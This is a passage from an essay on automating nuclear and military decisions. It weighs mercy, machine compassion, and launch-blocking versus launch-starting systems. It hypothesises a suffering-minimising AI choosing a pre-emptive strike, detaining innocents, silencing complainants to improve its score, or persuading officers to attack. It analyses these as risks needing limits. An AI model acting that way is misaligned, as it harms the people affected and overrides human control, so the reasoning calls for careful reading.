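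The argument from mercy is different, because sparing someone isn't the same as avoiding an error. The laws of war generally allow soldiers to kill an enemy fighter who hasn't surrendered, even one who is running away, so a robot that followed them perfectly could shoot someone a human soldier might spare. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he didn't shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers, because the man no longer seemed like an enemy.

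Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians but spare 30 enemy fighters whom they could lawfully have killed. Machines that wrongly killed five civilians and spared none of the fighters would make half as many errors but cause 25 more deaths. A count of only unlawful deaths would leave out the 30 fighters. Someone who cares about the suffering of enemies should count the fighters' deaths as well as the civilians'.

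Arkin could reply that a robot can be more merciful than a soldier because it has no life to protect. Designers could program it not to fire on anyone who poses no immediate danger, and it would follow that rule for friends and strangers alike, which people often don't. This reply is good but limited, because a rule covers only the cases its designers thought of, and a commander who wants more enemies dead can change it. Arkin also cites interviews from the Second World War suggesting that only about 15% of American riflemen fired at the enemy. Historians doubt that figure, but if it is even partly right, reluctance to kill has saved people whom a robot army would have shot.

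Mercy would matter most after a nuclear attack. If Breck had destroyed Arden's cities, retaliating might kill tens of millions of people in Breck without saving anyone in Arden, unless it stopped further attacks. The philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out in 1978 that it might be right to threaten retaliation to prevent war, but wrong to carry out the threat. The officer in Perimeter's bunker could refuse to retaliate. Some strategists might want a fully automatic system because nobody could refuse.

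Better accuracy would therefore weaken the argument from responsibility and often outweigh the argument from dignity. It would barely affect the argument from mercy, because an automatic system that correctly identified the attacker would still kill the attacker's children.

### Whether a machine could be compassionate

A designer might try to build mercy into the machine. But feeling compassion, acting as compassion requires and serving compassionate people are different things. A good nurse feels compassion and acts on it, while a smoke alarm does neither but still serves people who want to protect their neighbours from fire.

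Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, deny that AI can do the first. In health care, they argue, AI can't have real empathy because it can't experience emotion, and pretending otherwise is wrong because patients in distress deserve human empathy (San Francisco State University, *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy*, 2021). According to Graves and Compson, they also worry that a machine that could recognise emotions without sharing them would be good at manipulating people.

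Whether a machine needs to care about people depends on its job. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes assistance, where AI only has to help, from therapy, where a patient may need to feel that someone truly cares. *In praise of empathic AI* sets aside whether AI feels anything and asks when its expressions of empathy do people good. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* objects that patients expect that they and their doctor will recognise each other as people, which a chatbot can't offer. These questions are serious for a chatbot that talks to a lonely teenager, but they hardly arise for software that checks whether sunlight caused a satellite's missile warning, because nobody needs that software to care about them.

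The proposals for compassionate machines mostly concern the ability to act as compassion requires. Ray writes about compassion algorithms, but neither his publisher nor Inner Light gives a formula, training method or test for one.

Graves and Compson adopt five elements of compassion from psychology: recognising suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling for the person in distress, tolerating the discomfort this causes, and being moved to help. They describe two ways to build compassion into AI. The first would give AI something like feelings, perhaps even its own substitute for suffering, on the theory that a machine without empathy will behave like a psychopath. The second would treat the motive to help as more basic than the feeling, so that the machine detects suffering and acts to relieve it.

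The second way is closer to existing technology, since programs can already guess emotions from faces and voices. But recognising distress is not the same as recognising suffering, as Graves and Compson admit, and someone hiding from an air raid in a cellar may not be visible to any camera. They want the relief of suffering to be an explicit goal rather than a proxy, but a computer would still need a measure of suffering, which would be another proxy.

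*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) recommends the vow of a Bodhisattva as a "design principle" for AI. In Buddhist tradition, a Bodhisattva seeks awakening for the sake of all sentient life. The paper defines stress as the gap between how things are and how they would ideally be, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and seek that relief. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar around it. A dog has wider concerns but probably can't care about something 100 miles away and two months ahead. A person who takes the vow commits to caring about every being, without limit in space or time.

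Doctor and colleagues compare the Bodhisattva with Māra, a demon who wants all beings to go on suffering. Māra's concern is also universal, but he wants only to keep things as they are, so they judge him less intelligent. The comparison is ingenious but not very reassuring, because a wide concern doesn't make a machine's judgment good. They acknowledge that taking the vow doesn't extend a person's physical reach. Someone also has to specify the ideal state. Arden and Breck both want the strait, so moving closer to one's ideal means moving further from the other's.

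Compassion of this kind would also conflict with automatic retaliation. A machine that cared about every being would refuse to destroy Breck, even after Arden had been destroyed. If Breck knew that, the machine would not deter an attack. A government could still use compassionate software to prevent a war, but it would have little reason to rely on it to carry out threats.

### Reducing suffering by force

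Suppose a government told a machine to minimise suffering and let it choose the means. Suppose also that a war with a rival state would kill 100 million people, and that a pre-emptive strike would certainly prevent the war but kill two million. The machine would choose to strike if it estimated the chance of war at more than 2%. If it estimated 3% and the true chance was 1%, it would kill two million people to prevent an expected one million deaths. Nobody could check whether the chance was 1% or 3%, because such a war has never happened.

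Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose 100 plans would each save no lives on balance, and the machine's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one million lives. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to save about 2.5 million. Drastic plans tend to have the largest errors because nobody has tried them, so the machine would be especially likely to pick one.

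The machine could favour coercion for similar reasons. Detaining 10,000 innocent people for a year would cause much less suffering than an epidemic, so the machine might favour detaining them even if this made an epidemic only slightly less likely. If it measured suffering by people's complaints, it could also improve its score by silencing people. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a duty to kill everyone painlessly. *The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion*, published in January 2026, warns that an unconstrained AI might see humans as inefficient beings to subdue, and offers Buddhist compassion as a remedy. However, a badly stated goal of compassion could also lead an AI to subdue people.

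Graves and Compson think an understanding that everyone suffers would stop AI from helping one person by greatly increasing the suffering of others. It would, but it wouldn't stop the machine from harming a few people to spare many, which is the argument for a first strike. They also cite the idea that Buddhist wisdom works like a compass, through repeated small corrections, rather than a telescope fixed on a distant goal. This idea is more useful to an engineer, because a machine that is allowed to take only small, reversible steps can't launch a first strike, whatever it calculates.

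Designers could also forbid the machine to attack or detain people, so that no estimate of future benefits could justify either, and prevent it from altering the measure of suffering. They could have it treat people's refusal as a reason to stop, even if it predicts that they would be better off if it continued. Each of these limits would sometimes prevent a good action. A machine that couldn't attack might still persuade an officer to attack, so its builders would have to restrict what it could recommend as well as what it could do.

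### Stopping an attack and starting one

The simplest limit is to let a machine stop or delay a nuclear launch but never start one. Machines already have a modest version of this power. Many nuclear weapons won't arm without a code, or until their sensors detect the forces of a real flight. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps towards exploding, but a simple switch prevented the last step.

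In the earlier example of one accidental war in 10,000 years, a machine that blocked 90% of launches ordered because of a false alarm would cut the risk to one in 100,000 years. If it could also launch by itself, and did so on one false alarm in a thousand, it would add a risk of one war in 10,000 years and cancel the benefit. So the same program can make the country safer or less safe, depending on whether it can only block launches or also start them. The protection would also disappear if leaders came to rely on the machine and ordered launches on false alarms ten times as often.

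Governments promise to keep humans in control mainly to prevent a launch that no responsible person wants. A machine that delays a launch seems to break that promise because it overrules a human, but people can still launch later. O'Brien's rule that a computer must never make a strategic decision is too broad if it would forbid such a machine.

Delay is sometimes dangerous. If a missile is seconds away from a ship, the crew may die if the ship's gun can't fire without human permission. Letting a machine start firing is easier to justify in this case, because the target is an object and the deaths that waiting could cause can't be undone. The crew could still switch the gun off when airliners are near.

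The harm from wrongly delaying a nuclear launch depends on which weapons would survive the delay. Suppose one country, Arden, has 100 missiles in silos and 60 at sea. If the machine wrongly blocks a launch during a real attack, Arden may lose every missile in its silos, but the 60 at sea should be enough to deter almost anyone. Another country, Breck, also has 100 missiles in silos but only five elsewhere. If the machine had a 5% chance of wrongly delaying a launch, an attacker would still face all 105 missiles in 19 cases out of 20. But an attacker who learned how to trigger the delay would face only five, and might hope to shoot those down.

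A machine that could block launches forever would be worse, because a fault or an intruder could disarm the country. The delay should therefore expire automatically, perhaps an hour after the first warheads would have landed, and two senior people acting together should be able to end it early. It shouldn't apply to submarines, since they can wait without help. Even with these limits, Breck would be unwise to accept such a machine before moving more of its missiles out of reach of a first strike.
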